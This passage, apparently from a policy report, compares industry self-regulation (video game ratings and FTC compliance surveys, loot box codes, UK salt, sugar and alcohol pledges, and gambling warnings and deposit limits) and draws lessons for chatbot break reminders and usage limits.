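American video game makers adopted their code under a more explicit threat. In February 1994, Senator Joseph Lieberman and two colleagues introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have created a federal commission on game ratings and given the industry one year to develop a voluntary system. The commission would dissolve if it judged that system adequate. Otherwise, it could write compulsory rules on what companies had to tell buyers about violence and sex in their games. The bill would also have exempted companies' talks about ratings from antitrust law, as long as they did not organise a boycott.

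By July, twelve manufacturers, including Sega and Nintendo, had formed a trade association and set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Its ratings ran from "Early Childhood" to "Adults Only", with "Mature" for players aged 17 and over. Supermarket News' *Rating system gets 2 senators' votes* reported Lieberman's promise that he and a fellow senator would drop their bills once the ratings were in place. The industry was openly regulating itself to avoid legislation, and both sides understood the terms.

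But the labels didn't stop shops from selling the games to children. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look into the marketing of violent entertainment to children. In the summer of 2000, six years after the ESRB's launch, unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 tried to buy M-rated games in shops, and the FTC (2000) reported that they succeeded 85% of the time. It also found that companies had aimed 83 of the 118 violent M-rated games it examined at children under 17.

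The FTC did not ask Congress for a law, and it noted that constitutional protection of free speech made self-regulation especially important here. It asked the industry to monitor compliance and punish violations. It also kept sending children into game retailers, music shops and cinemas. The table combines the series in the FTC (2007) release with later results.

| Share of 13- to 16-year-olds able to buy | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
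|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated video game | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Music CD with an explicit-content label | 85% | 90% | 83% | 76% | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| Cinema ticket for an R-rated film | 46% | 48% | 36% | 39% | 28% | 33% | 24% |

The fall for games is real, but comparing the endpoints overstates it somewhat. In a survey of 406 shops in late 2005 and early 2006, the FTC found that children could buy M-rated games at 35% of national sellers and 63% of local and regional ones. The FTC's published results by retailer show that the 13% for 2010–11 comes entirely from six big chains. It is therefore fairer to compare that figure with the 35%, and independent shops may have improved less.

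### What the repeated surveys did

The surveys gave shops a number that they couldn't dispute or choose. In the 2013 column *FTC Survey*, the Entertainment Merchants Association, which represents the retailers, called the first result a wake-up call. Shops reviewed their policies and retrained their staff. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that stores posted signs about the ratings and that cash registers prompted clerks to ask for identification. Most of the big game retailers also joined an ESRB council that sent its own undercover shoppers twice a year, according to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009).

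The FTC also named the chains. In 2009 Toys "R" Us was the only retailer far behind the rest, selling M-rated games to 44% of the young shoppers. In the next survey the figure was 10%. The samples for single chains are small (31 visits to Toys "R" Us in the later survey), so chance may explain part of the change, but the 2009 figure would have embarrassed the company's executives when it appeared in a federal report.

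Publicity alone was not enough. When the FTC tested music shops in the same way, they also started out selling to 85% of the children, and in 2009 they were still selling to 72%. Shops' ability to refuse children does not explain the difference either. In 2012 the FTC found that Target refused to sell an M-rated game to any of 37 young shoppers but sold R-rated DVDs, which carry the same age limit, to 51% of them.

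The most likely explanation is that game retailers had more reason to act on the results. States kept trying to restrict the sale of violent games, and the retailers' association fought these laws in court. In its column, the association called enforcement in shops the industry's "best argument against government regulation". The Tobacco Institute had a similarly self-interested motive when it promoted "We Card" to lawmakers, but the game retailers needed good figures from an agency they did not control, so the way to get the political benefit was to refuse the sale.

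The video game industry did benefit from its rating system. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on selling violent games to minors. It ruled mainly on free speech grounds but also cited the ESRB system and the FTC's findings as evidence that parents had little unmet need for the law. Justice Breyer objected that 20% of minors could still buy M-rated games. The majority replied that some gap in compliance is unavoidable and cited a study in which about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to people under the legal age. No federal law on game sales followed the 1994 bill, so legal duties can't explain the decline in the table.

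Stores' refusals to sell violent games to children are a limited measure of protection. A child who is turned away can ask a friend or a parent to buy the game, and the FTC counted purchases, not hours of play. The Court also found the evidence that violent games harm children unpersuasive, so even refusing every sale might have done little for their wellbeing.

The video game industry's code also had gaps in coverage. In 2009, the FTC tried to buy M-rated games with gift cards on six retailers' websites, and all six allowed it. Three asked for some confirmation of age, but a child could lie. Most mobile phone games had no ESRB rating.

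### Loot boxes

Many players now also encounter loot boxes on their phones. These are bundles of random rewards that players buy inside a game with real money. A player might pay for a box hoping for a rare character and get something nearly worthless. Critics worry about overspending and about children learning to gamble.

In mid-2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, announced a label for games that sell random items. In *Beneath the label*, Leon Xiao (2023), who studies loot box regulation, judged compliance unsatisfactory, both with the two boards' labels and with those of the International Age Rating Coalition, which rates games in app stores. Compliance was poor even though the labels only require companies to disclose what they sell.

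Publishers outside China had also generally accepted, as self-regulation, that they should disclose the odds of winning each reward. *What are the odds?* (Xiao et al., 2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain and again found poor compliance. In China, where the law requires disclosure, an earlier check found that 95.6% of games complied. The two markets differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that legal penalties matter.

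The British government chose to try self-regulation before legislation. It asked the trade body UK Interactive Entertainment (Ukie) to address loot boxes, and Ukie published a set of principles in 2023. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, says in *Research reveals “non-existent” enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes* that these include promises to restrict children's access to loot boxes and to be lenient when parents ask for refunds.

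Xiao and Lund then audited compliance with the principles. Reviewers approved their plan in March 2024, and the two certified that they had not yet seen the data that would answer their questions, which made it harder to adjust the method to suit the result. They published their findings in May 2025 in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*. Figueiredo (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that none of the 100 top iPhone games had effective age checks before purchases. The Royal Society (2025), whose journal published the audit, wrote that the most popular games frequently broke many of the rules.

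Ukie rejected the study and took its concerns to the government department responsible for the industry. The audit covered only iPhone games, so console publishers may do better. But if even a tenth of such iPhone games had effective checks, a random sample of 100 would almost always include at least one. Xiao and Lund called for stricter law on loot boxes and better enforcement of existing consumer law.

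### Differences among the codes

Chemical makers, game retailers and loot-box publishers all acted while governments were considering regulation, so that threat alone doesn't explain why only the retailers clearly changed what they did. What outsiders measured, and how easily, mattered more. The FTC tested the exact behaviour the retailers had promised to change, and anyone could understand the result. Emissions figures for chemicals were public, but economists needed years of statistical work to isolate the effect of Responsible Care, and later auditors certified management systems rather than emissions. Xiao's audits, like the FTC's, tested conduct directly, but he had no official power, and the publishers had already avoided a loot-box law before anyone tested the principles.

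The consequences of breaking a code also mattered. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Twice, the institute sent its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator behind it and never used expulsion, its only serious penalty.

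The promises also differed in how much they cost to keep. A shop that refuses to sell a game to a 14-year-old loses one sale, or perhaps none if a parent comes back to buy it. A publisher that puts an effective age check in front of its loot boxes may lose a young customer's spending for as long as he plays, and a chemical firm may have to rebuild part of a plant. The game retailers' record is good evidence that public measurement can make an industry keep a promise that costs it little, but much weaker evidence that measurement would be enough when keeping the promise is expensive.

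## Food and drink pledges in Britain

American game shops kept a promise that cost them little once a federal agency began to measure their compliance. British food and drink companies have made promises that could cost them more, because salt, sugar and alcohol are much of what people like about their products. Britain is also a good place to compare looser schemes with stricter ones, because its governments have tried both on similar products within a few years of each other.

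### Salt targets with a threat behind them

Most of the salt people eat in rich countries is already in the food when they buy it. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), an independent public body, set out to cut average intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how the agency consulted the industry and in 2006 published targets for 85 types of food. The agency also kept a databank of salt levels in processed foods, ran a public campaign, and commissioned surveys in which adults collected all their urine for 24 hours. The body excretes most of the sodium it takes in, so urine is a better guide to salt intake than what people remember eating.

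The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory. They also helped with a problem that no company could solve alone. A baker who cuts salt sharply may lose customers to saltier rivals, but if all bakers cut it slowly, customers may not notice. Between 2004 and 2011, manufacturers reduced the salt in breakfast cereals by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that average salt intake in England fell from 9.5 to 8.1 grams between 2003 and 2011. The fall was well short of the goal but large for a scheme without legal force.

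### The Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 Britain's new government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies, charities and public bodies signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, argued that such partnerships could "secure more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation" (quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*).

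The Deal gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own salt targets. Industry representatives also held 16 of the 21 seats on its main steering group and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol group, including the chair, according to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal: Using a Systems-Level Analysis*.

Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, took part in the early talks on alcohol but refused to sign the responsibility deal. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* lists their reasons, which included conflicts of interest and uncertainty about what would happen to companies that broke their pledges. The Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal* summarised the second complaint as "all carrot and no stick".

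### Salt intake after 2011

In 2019, epidemiologists estimated how the switch to the Deal had affected salt intake. They used an interrupted time series, which fits separate trends to the years before and after an event and tests whether the slope changed. Before 2011, daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year among men and 0.12 grams among women. Afterwards, it fell by 0.11 and 0.07 grams a year.

To estimate the resulting illness, the researchers simulated the English population twice, once with salt intake falling at the old rate and once at the new one. The gap in daily intake widens every year, by 0.09 grams for men, so after seven years they would be eating about 0.6 grams more salt a day at the new rate. In the model, extra salt raises blood pressure, which causes heart disease and strokes after a typical delay of five years. Extra salt also causes stomach cancer after about eight years.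 The researchers estimated that the new rate led to roughly 9,900 additional cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018.

These numbers depend heavily on assuming that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at a steady rate. The first cuts in salt are probably the easiest, so the decline might have slowed under any policy. When the researchers assumed the decline would level off, the estimates dropped to 6,100 and 1,000 cases. The cancer figure is the weaker of the two, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the link between salt and stomach cancer doubtful.

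The change in how fast salt intake fell is uncertain. The main analysis included only two surveys from 2011 onwards, and the first took place in the year the Deal began. Public Health England's *New PHE data on salt consumption levels* gave average intake as 8.8 grams in 2005/06, 8.5 in 2011 and 8.0 in 2014, so intake fell faster per year after 2011 than before. The 2019 study used a longer series, adjusted for changes in measuring instruments. Action on Salt's *National Diet and Nutrition Survey* describes a later official analysis that found no statistically significant change since 2008/09, which would mean that progress stalled before the Deal began. By contrast, *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* reports a 16% fall in sodium between 2008/09 and 2016/17, based on food diaries, although people often leave things out of these.

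It is therefore hard to be confident that the Deal caused thousands of illnesses. But there is little sign of the quicker progress Lansley promised. Official surveys put average salt intake at 8.4 grams in 2018/19, still far above the 6 grams the FSA had wanted by 2010. Even if the slowdown is real, the government had weakened the targets, the threat of compulsion and the public campaign at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most.

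Outside measurement of the companies' progress also came late. Just Food noted that the industry had reported its own progress on salt until 2018, when officials published the first detailed assessment based on commercial data. According to Food Manufacture's *‘Mixed progress’ on salt reduction targets* (2018), companies had met 52% of the average targets for 2017; retailers had met 73% and manufacturers 37%.

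The government then set targets for 2024. Bandy and colleagues estimate that meeting them in full would prevent about 103,000 cases of heart disease and 25,000 strokes over 20 years. But a health minister said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2026), that the next urine survey would start in late 2026 and report in 2029, five years after the deadline.

### A sugar target and a sugar tax

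In 2016, the government both started a voluntary sugar reduction programme and announced a sugar tax. The programme asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's intake. The tax, the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, took effect in April 2018 and applies to packaged soft drinks with added sugar.

The table shows results from the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Sugar reduction* (2022), the final official assessment of the programme.

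| Product | Scheme | Change in average sugar content | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks subject to the levy | Tax | −46% | 2015–2020 |
| All foods in the programme, bought for home | Voluntary | −3.5% | 2015–2020 |
| Breakfast cereals | Voluntary | −14.9% | 2015–2020 |
| Yogurts | Voluntary | −13.5% | 2015–2020 |
| Biscuits | Voluntary | −3.1% | 2015–2020 |
| Chocolate | Voluntary | −0.9% | 2015–2020 |
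| Packaged milk-based drinks (added sugar) | Voluntary | −29.7% | 2017–2020 |
| Milkshakes from cafés and restaurants (added sugar) | Voluntary | +12.7% | 2017–2020 |

Much of the levy's effect comes from its tiers. As of March 2026, a company pays nothing on a drink with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 19.4p a litre from 5 grams up to 8, and 25.9p a litre from 8 grams upwards. A company that sells 10 million litres a year of a drink with 5.2 grams owes £1.94 million. If it cuts the sugar by about 6%, to 4.9 grams, it owes nothing. Under a tax on each gram of sugar, the same cut would reduce the bill by only about 6%.

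Companies responded as one would expect from this arithmetic. Researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) found that drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams rose from 2% of the litres sold before the levy to 10% afterwards. They attribute nearly 80% of the fall in sugar intake from soft drinks to new recipes and the rest to shoppers switching to other drinks.

Many companies changed their recipes before they owed any tax. *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), a government paper, reports that 51.7% of the soft drinks on supermarket websites were above the levy's sugar threshold before the tax was announced, compared with 17.9% in February 2019. The Treasury had expected to collect £520 million in the first year but collected £240 million. The low receipts were a sign of success, because the tax was meant to make companies avoid it by changing their recipes.

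The gains have lasted. Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* reports that the total sugar sold in these drinks fell by 39.8% between 2015 and 2024, even though people bought 13.5% more of them. By contrast, the total sugar sold in foods covered by the voluntary programme rose by 7.1% between 2015 and 2020, partly because people ate more at home in the first months of the pandemic.

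### Why 46% against 3.5% is not a fair contest

Drinks are easier to change than biscuits. The sugar in lemonade mainly makes it sweet, so a manufacturer can replace it with water and a small amount of sweetener. In a biscuit, sugar also provides bulk, crispness and colour. If a biscuit is 30% sugar, a 20% cut removes 6 grams from every 100, and replacing them with starch or fat may leave the biscuit with as many calories as before. Under the voluntary programme, sugar fell far more in yogurts and cereals than in chocolate, which fits this explanation.

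Packaged milk drinks are a closer comparison. They were exempt from the levy, and the government asked their makers to cut sugar voluntarily by 20% by 2021. The makers cut added sugar by almost 30%, a year early. This is probably the best result of any British sugar pledge, and it means that the lack of a tax can't fully explain the result for biscuits.

But the makers of milk drinks had seen the levy imposed on other soft drinks, and the government could end their exemption, as it will in January 2028. They may have cut sugar partly to keep the exemption. Cafés and restaurants had the same target for their milkshakes, which the levy was not designed to cover, and the average sugar content of those milkshakes rose. The figures for cafés and restaurants are rougher than those for shops because they count each product equally, however popular it is.

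Restaurants have continued to lag. O’Hagan, Pechey and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to voluntary UK sugar, salt, and calorie reduction targets*, checked 3,099 menu items from 21 large chains in 2024, four years after the sugar deadline. Only 36% of the items with a sugar target met it. Adherence varied considerably among chains with similar menus, which suggests many could improve without selling a different kind of food.

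The levy also has a weakness, because a company whose drink contains 4.9 grams of sugar has no tax reason to cut further. The government will therefore lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in 2028. It first proposed 4 grams, but accepted some of the industry's objections about cost and taste. The IFS expects the 2028 changes to cut average purchases by 0.3 calories per person per day, compared with 18 for the original levy.

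### The billion units

*Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?* (Gornall, 2014) describes the best-known alcohol pledge of the Responsibility Deal. In March 2012, 33 producers and retailers promised to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market by December 2015, mainly by offering weaker drinks. A unit is 10 ml of pure alcohol, about the amount in a single measure of spirits. A billion units was about 2% of annual sales.

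In December 2014 the Department of Health announced that the companies had beaten the target two years early, with 1.3 billion units removed. Its calculation was

units removed = volume sold in 2011 × (average strength in 2011 − average strength in 2013).

Nearly all of the claimed reduction came from beer, whose average strength fell from 4.4% to 4.1%.

Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015), in *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'*, asked the department to withdraw the report. One of their objections is that the formula assumes people drink the same volume as before at a lower strength. Suppose a town drinks 100 litres of beer at 5%, or 500 units. If a brewer launches a 2% beer and people drink 20 litres of it on top of their usual amount, they consume 540 units. But average strength falls to 4.5%, so the formula gives 450 units, a reduction of 50.

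Holmes and colleagues also dispute the data, arguing that 870 million of the 1.3 billion units came from a 2011 change in how the tax authority recorded beer. If they are right, at most 430 million units are left, less than half the target. Some of those may have nothing to do with the pledge, because in 2011 the government also raised the tax on strong beer and lowered it on weak beer. That gave brewers a reason to sell weaker beer whether or not they had signed the pledge.

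The department had also changed its method after public health experts resigned from the group monitoring the pledge. Its first interim report found a reduction of 253 million units of alcohol, but the original method would have shown an increase of 359 million. The choice of method made little difference to the second report. One of the three critics, Petra Meier, advised the Institute of Alcohol Studies, which had refused to join the Deal, but readers can check the arithmetic. The critics thought that the pledge might be impossible to evaluate with the available data and recommended replacing it with something measurable. They did not conclude that it was bad for health.

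By then the pledge had become politically useful. The government's 2012 alcohol strategy had proposed a minimum price per unit, but ministers had carried out few of its measures and increasingly pointed to the billion units instead. FDBusiness' *Latest Voluntary Action Plan to Tackle Harmful Drinking Unveiled* quotes the next health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, citing them as evidence of "real progress". The pledge seems to have pre-empted regulation, though ministers might have dropped minimum pricing anyway.

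### Pledging what was already planned

A company can fully keep a pledge without changing anything if it promises what it was going to do anyway. Evaluators use the term "additionality" for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the pledge. They can't directly observe what would have happened, so they have to infer it.

In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues examined whether the Deal had brought about the actions companies listed under four of its alcohol pledges, on labelling, under-age sales, advertising and alcohol content. They found 432 mentions of specific actions in the plans that signatories had published. Researchers judged each plan independently, then compared their verdicts in pairs. They concluded that the Deal had probably brought about 11% of the actions and possibly another 24%. The remaining 65% had already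 happened or were under way when the Deal began. For example, drinks companies had agreed with the government on health labels in 2007 and had largely introduced them by 2011.

The researchers based these judgments on documents that the companies wrote, and some companies may have described their plans badly. However, the researchers took the plans at face value, and companies have an incentive to present their pledges as new, so the true share of new actions could well be lower than estimated.

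The pledge on alcohol content did best, with 36% of its signatories' commitments probably due to the Deal and 43% possibly due to it. But of 32 signatories, 18 planned to promote weaker drinks or make them easier to buy, while only one planned to offer smaller measures and none planned to make them the default in pubs. Weaker drinks can bring in new customers, whereas smaller measures may just lead people to buy less. Among signatories that reported progress, the share removing alcohol from existing products fell from 45% in 2013 to 28% in 2014.

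Reporting on progress also declined. In 2012 the form for the labelling pledge had eight questions asking for numbers on progress, but in 2013 it had a single question, which asked companies to describe what they had done. The share of signatories with new or possibly new plans that sent in a report fell from 92% to 75% the year after, and 14% of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text word for word.

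A company can honestly pledge to do something it already planned. Publishing the plan can make it harder to abandon when a new manager arrives or sales dip, and a public list of what leading companies already do may push others to copy them. But such a pledge requires too little of the company to be evidence of sincerity. To tell whether a pledge is new, an outsider has to know what the company was already doing and had decided to do before it signed.

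### Speed, cooperation and cost

Lansley's argument for pledges was reasonable in principle. A law takes time to draft and pass, companies know their own recipes, and a regulator setting targets for 85 kinds of food needs their help. By January 2015, 753 organisations had signed up to the Deal.

The sugar programme and the levy offer the closest comparison of speed, and the levy worked much faster, even allowing for the differences between reformulating soft drinks and biscuits. The tax was announced two years ahead, which gave companies a date to work towards, and they acted before it took effect. The FSA's salt programme and the levy also involved cooperation, through long consultations with industry. The Deal went further by giving industry influence over the targets and the reporting, and it lost several of the main health organisations in the process.

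A stronger argument against the tax is that it hurts some consumers. Shoppers who buy taxed drinks pay more, and people who understood the risks but liked the old recipes are worse off when manufacturers change them. A pledge avoids these harms mainly when it leaves the product unchanged.

FoodBev Media's *UK food manufacturers cut salt, sugar and calories by nearly a fifth* reports figures from the manufacturers' trade body on how much branded products contributed to the salt, sugar and calories sold in British groceries over five years. That contribution can fall because companies improve their recipes, but also because shoppers switch to supermarkets' own brands.

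Some manufacturers now want everyone to report on the same terms. *Leading manufacturers commit to reporting on healthy food sales* (West, 2026) reports that in September 2026 five of the biggest promised to publish their sales of healthy food from the following year. FoodNavigator's *Carlsberg Britvic and Danone spearhead calls for mandatory health reporting in UK* (2026) describes two large companies' support for making such reporting a legal duty. Companies with healthier products would look good under such a rule, so their support is partly self-interested. But unlike a pledge under the Deal, a legal duty would bind them even if their figures became embarrassing. The government has said it will require all large food businesses to report by the end of the current Parliament.

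## Gambling warnings, reminders and voluntary limits

British gambling companies have mostly relied on customers to restrain themselves, whereas shoppers don't have to do anything when a company takes sugar out of a yogurt. The gambling companies print slogans that urge restraint, remind people how long they have been playing, and let them set spending limits. These measures are the closest earlier match to break reminders and self-set limits in chatbots. In both cases, a message interrupts someone at a screen, the person decides how to respond, and the company holds the record of what they did.

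The comparison between gambling and AI chatbots is imperfect. A gambler mostly loses money, which he can cap in advance, but a distressed teenager can come to harm in a ten-minute chat that no time limit would have stopped. Gambling companies also have a simpler reason to dislike limits, because they earn more when customers bet more. A chatbot user on a flat subscription pays the same however long he talks.

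### "When the fun stops, stop"

The Senet Group, an industry body, launched the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" in 2015, according to its foreword to Revealing Reality's *In control* (2019). Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues reported in *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling* (2020) that 40% of British gambling adverts carried the slogan, and described three experiments on whether it worked.

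In the first, 500 people could place nine 10p bets on an FA Cup final or keep the money. Those who saw the slogan placed 41.3% of the bets they were offered, compared with 37.8% for those who did not see it. The industry objected that the researchers had left out the logos that accompany the slogan, that the stakes were too small, and that participants were not gambling with their own money.

The team then changed the design, using updated messages from the industry's website and paying each participant a £3 bonus for an earlier task. Participants could keep the bonus or gamble any amount of it. In one experiment, 1,500 people could play online roulette with no message, a yellow message or a black-and-white one. In the other, 1,000 people could bet on football with or without the yellow message. The researchers recorded whether each person bet none, all or part of the bonus and, if part,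 what share.

The slogan did not reduce gambling in any of the three experiments. The only clear difference was in the roulette game, where people who saw a message bet a larger share of their money. In May 2022, the same researchers published *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" safer gambling message*, a randomised study of the slogan, in *The Lancet Public Health*.

Losing a £3 bonus is still very different from losing a week's wages. The slogan is also meant for people who have stopped enjoying gambling, and few people reach that point in a short online task. The experiments also could not detect a slow change in attitudes after years of adverts. They are a fair test of whether seeing the slogan makes people bet less at that moment, and there is no sign that it does.

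The industry's next slogan, "Take time to think", also had no positive effect on immediate gambling, according to Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues in *Not always as advertised* (2025). Their own experiment tested television adverts in which gambling companies promote tools such as deposit limits. They asked 2,741 online gamblers about their urge to gamble before and after a 30-second advert. The companies' "safer gambling" adverts increased the urge compared with adverts for furniture, coffee and wood preservative. The study measured urges rather than bets, but the result is plausible because these adverts use the same branding and colours as the companies' ordinary ones. A charity's adverts, in which people described the harm they had suffered, reduced the urge.

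### The bookmakers' code

In September 2013, the Association of British Bookmakers, the trade body for betting shops, launched a code covering fixed-odds betting terminals, roulette-style machines on which a customer could stake up to £100 a spin. *ABB Code for Responsible Gambling and Player Protection* (Salis, Wardle and colleagues, 2015) describes an alert that appeared during play when someone had played for 30 minutes or put in £250, and an option for players to set their own limits on time or money. The bookmakers also promised better staff training. In a launch announcement carried by PoliticsHome, the gambling researcher Mark Griffiths called some of the measures "innovative and potentially world-leading".

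Salis and colleagues evaluated the code for NatCen, a social research institute. Most participating shops introduced the whole code on 1 March 2014, but those in the West Midlands waited until 1 April. This let the researchers compare a month of machine records from shops with and without it. If a big football match or a payday had changed how people gambled in March, it would probably have done so in the West Midlands too.

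They found no statistical evidence that the code affected how long people played or how much they gambled and lost. Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *Bookmaker measures fail to protect FOBT problem gamblers* reports that they also found no effect on sessions over 30 minutes or on the share of sessions in which players used more than £250 in cash.

Players used the voluntary limits on betting machines in only 1,400 of 3.9 million sessions, or about one in 2,800, according to *Bookmakers' measures are failing to protect gambling addicts, report says* (Merrill, 2015). Even if all those players had stopped immediately, the average session would barely have changed, so the evaluation can't show whether a limit helps someone who sets one.

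The alerts appeared in just under 10% of sessions. They were meant for long or expensive sessions, so they should miss the short and cheap ones. The campaign group therefore puts too much weight on a leaked estimate by the bookmaker Ladbrokes that 92% of sessions would get no warning. It is more worrying that the researchers found no effect on sessions over 30 minutes, where every player should have seen an alert.

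The bookmakers' association replied that the research covered only the first four weeks and that the situation had since changed. The Responsible Gambling Trust, the industry-funded charity that commissioned the study, said it was too early to judge the code. Both points are reasonable. The industry also deserves some credit for funding an evaluation that produced unfavourable findings, although campaigners complained that the charity had delayed publication by nearly four months.

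The association next turned to software to identify risky play on the machines. In 2016 the accountancy firm PwC found considerable progress in the first three months. But it concluded that bookmakers could not yet be confident the systems were protecting customers, according to GambleAware (2020), as the Trust is now called.

### Pauses and personal figures

Besides prompting gamblers to think, a reminder can show them what they have spent or stop them from playing for a while.

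*The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure* (McGivern, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) reports a small laboratory study in which 45 casual gamblers played a rigged roulette game with play money. Messages about the player's own spending reduced later bets, but generic warnings did no better than the control messages.

Wording also affects how well gamblers understand the information they are given. *What socio technical innovations can help prevent or reduce gambling harms*, a University of Bristol review, describes an experiment in which Newall and colleagues gave 2,025 British gamblers one of two equivalent statements, either that a game "has an average percentage payout of 90%" or that it "keeps 10% of all money bet on average". Only 40% of people given the payout version understood it, compared with 70% of those given the other.

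British gambling operators must tell customers the odds, but they can decide how the warning looks. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022), in *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, found that operators overwhelmingly chose a confusing format, small type and obscure help screens.

Compulsory pauses have a stronger immediate effect if they last long enough. Hopfgartner and colleagues, whose work the Bristol review also covers, studied 23,234 online customers of Norway's state gambling company. After about an hour of continuous play, the site locked players out for 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. Players given the 15-minute break were the most likely to log out, and those who did stayed away longest. Once the experiment ended, most players went back to their old habits. The company had kept about 60% of customers on the existing 90-second break because it was worried about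 customer satisfaction.

Several British online casinos tried imposing a one-hour break. Auer and Griffiths looked at 2,021 customers who had deposited money at least ten times in a single day. The share who stopped depositing for the rest of the day rose from 27% to 68% with the break. The results for the next day's gambling were inconclusive.

A chatbot reminder with a "Keep chatting" button is weaker than any of these pauses because the user can dismiss it immediately. The gambling results suggest that a longer, compulsory break could end a session, but they give little reason to expect a lasting change in habits.

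### Deposit limits online

A deposit limit caps how much an online gambler can pay into his account each day, week or month. Forrest and colleagues found that 21.5% of about 140,000 British accounts had a limit in 2018–19. But according to the Behavioural Insights Team, more than a third of these limits were above £50,000. Excluding those, at most 14% of accounts had a meaningful limit.

One possible cause was the menu of amounts that operators offered, which typically started at £5 and could reach six figures. Large numbers can make a large limit seem normal. In spring 2020 the Behavioural Insights Team tested this idea with the bookmaker bet365. It invited 45,000 existing customers without a limit to set one, and randomly assigned them to three versions of the screen.

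| Version of the screen | Average limit, compared with the standard menu | Average deposits over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard menu, up to £100,000 | – | £445.96 |
| Menu up to £250, with a box for higher amounts | 45% lower | £426.37 |
| Empty text box | 46% lower | £360.78 |

The new screens nearly halved the limits people chose, but the differences in deposits were not statistically significant. Only 1,731 customers, or 4%, set a limit, which left too few people for a precise estimate. Many limits were also too high to restrict anybody, since someone who deposits £450 a month can do so under a limit of either £4,000 or £2,000.

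If the text box reduced deposits by 19%, as the raw averages suggest, total deposits among everyone invited would fall by less than 1%, because 4% of customers set a limit. This assumes that those who set limits were typical customers. The trial also compared one kind of limit with another, so it can't show how much people would have deposited with no limit.

Attempts to get more customers to set limits had modest results. When the Behavioural Insights Team redesigned an operator's email so that setting a limit took fewer steps, the share of customers who did so rose by 1.5 percentage points, but they did not gamble less. The team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) describes a second trial, at bet365, with 23,592 customers. Some could choose a reason for setting a limit, or write advice for someone else who was setting one, and later received it as a text message. The option to choose a reason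 reduced uptake from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the option to write advice reduced it to 3.6%, perhaps because they made the process longer. Neither had a detectable effect on deposits.

Timing may matter more than persuasion in getting customers to set limits. According to bet365, about half of its new customers set a limit when they register, compared with 4% of existing customers in the first trial. New customers may differ in other ways, but they are asked before they have formed any habits on the site.

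Defaults could help too. In an online experiment with 2,114 British adults, the Behavioural Insights Team required some participants to set a limit and gave them a changeable default of £50. This group chose average limits of £57 to £62, depending on how easy it was to change the amount, compared with £77 to £80 among people who started with an empty box. Nobody in the experiment was gambling, so the effect on spending is unknown. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022) found operators already using defaults for other purposes, with stakes and quick-deposit amounts preset above the minimum.

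### Limits that people can undo

Looking only at the people who set a voluntary limit can make it seem more effective than it is. Auer and colleagues, in another study from the Bristol review, followed customers of a European gambling site from early 2017 to early 2018. Among the heaviest gamblers who set a limit, the median amount wagered fell by 64%, from €22,179 to €8,042. But it also fell by 50% among similar gamblers who did not set one. People often come to a company's attention in an unusually heavy month and then cut back anyway. A chatbot company that reported only how much less its heaviest users chatted after switching on a limit would risk overstating the limit's effect in the same way.

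The type of limit also matters. Wohl and colleagues studied casino customers in Canada who could choose either a hard limit, which stopped them from playing, or a soft limit, which they could exceed. After enrolling, players with hard limits spent about 50% less per visit, while those with soft limits spent about 10% less but visited more often. However, only 61 people chose hard limits, compared with 2,387 who chose soft ones, and people who choose hard limits are probably already determined to cut down.

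In an Australian study of 6,313 customers with deposit limits, 72% raised their limits at some point. Some increases are harmless, but in Norway, people at medium or high risk of gambling problems were more likely than others to say they had raised a limit so they could spend as much as they wanted.

### What a working limit costs the company

A gambling company's revenue is its customers' losses. *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2020), a House of Lords committee report, discusses the result under the heading "the greater the problem, the higher the profit". On the European site, before any limits were set, the heaviest gamblers typically wagered about €22,000 in three months, and the lightest less than €10. Wagers overstate losses, because people bet their winnings again, and some heavy gamblers can afford to bet that much. Even so, losing a handful of heavy gamblers would reduce the company's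 revenue more than losing thousands of light ones.

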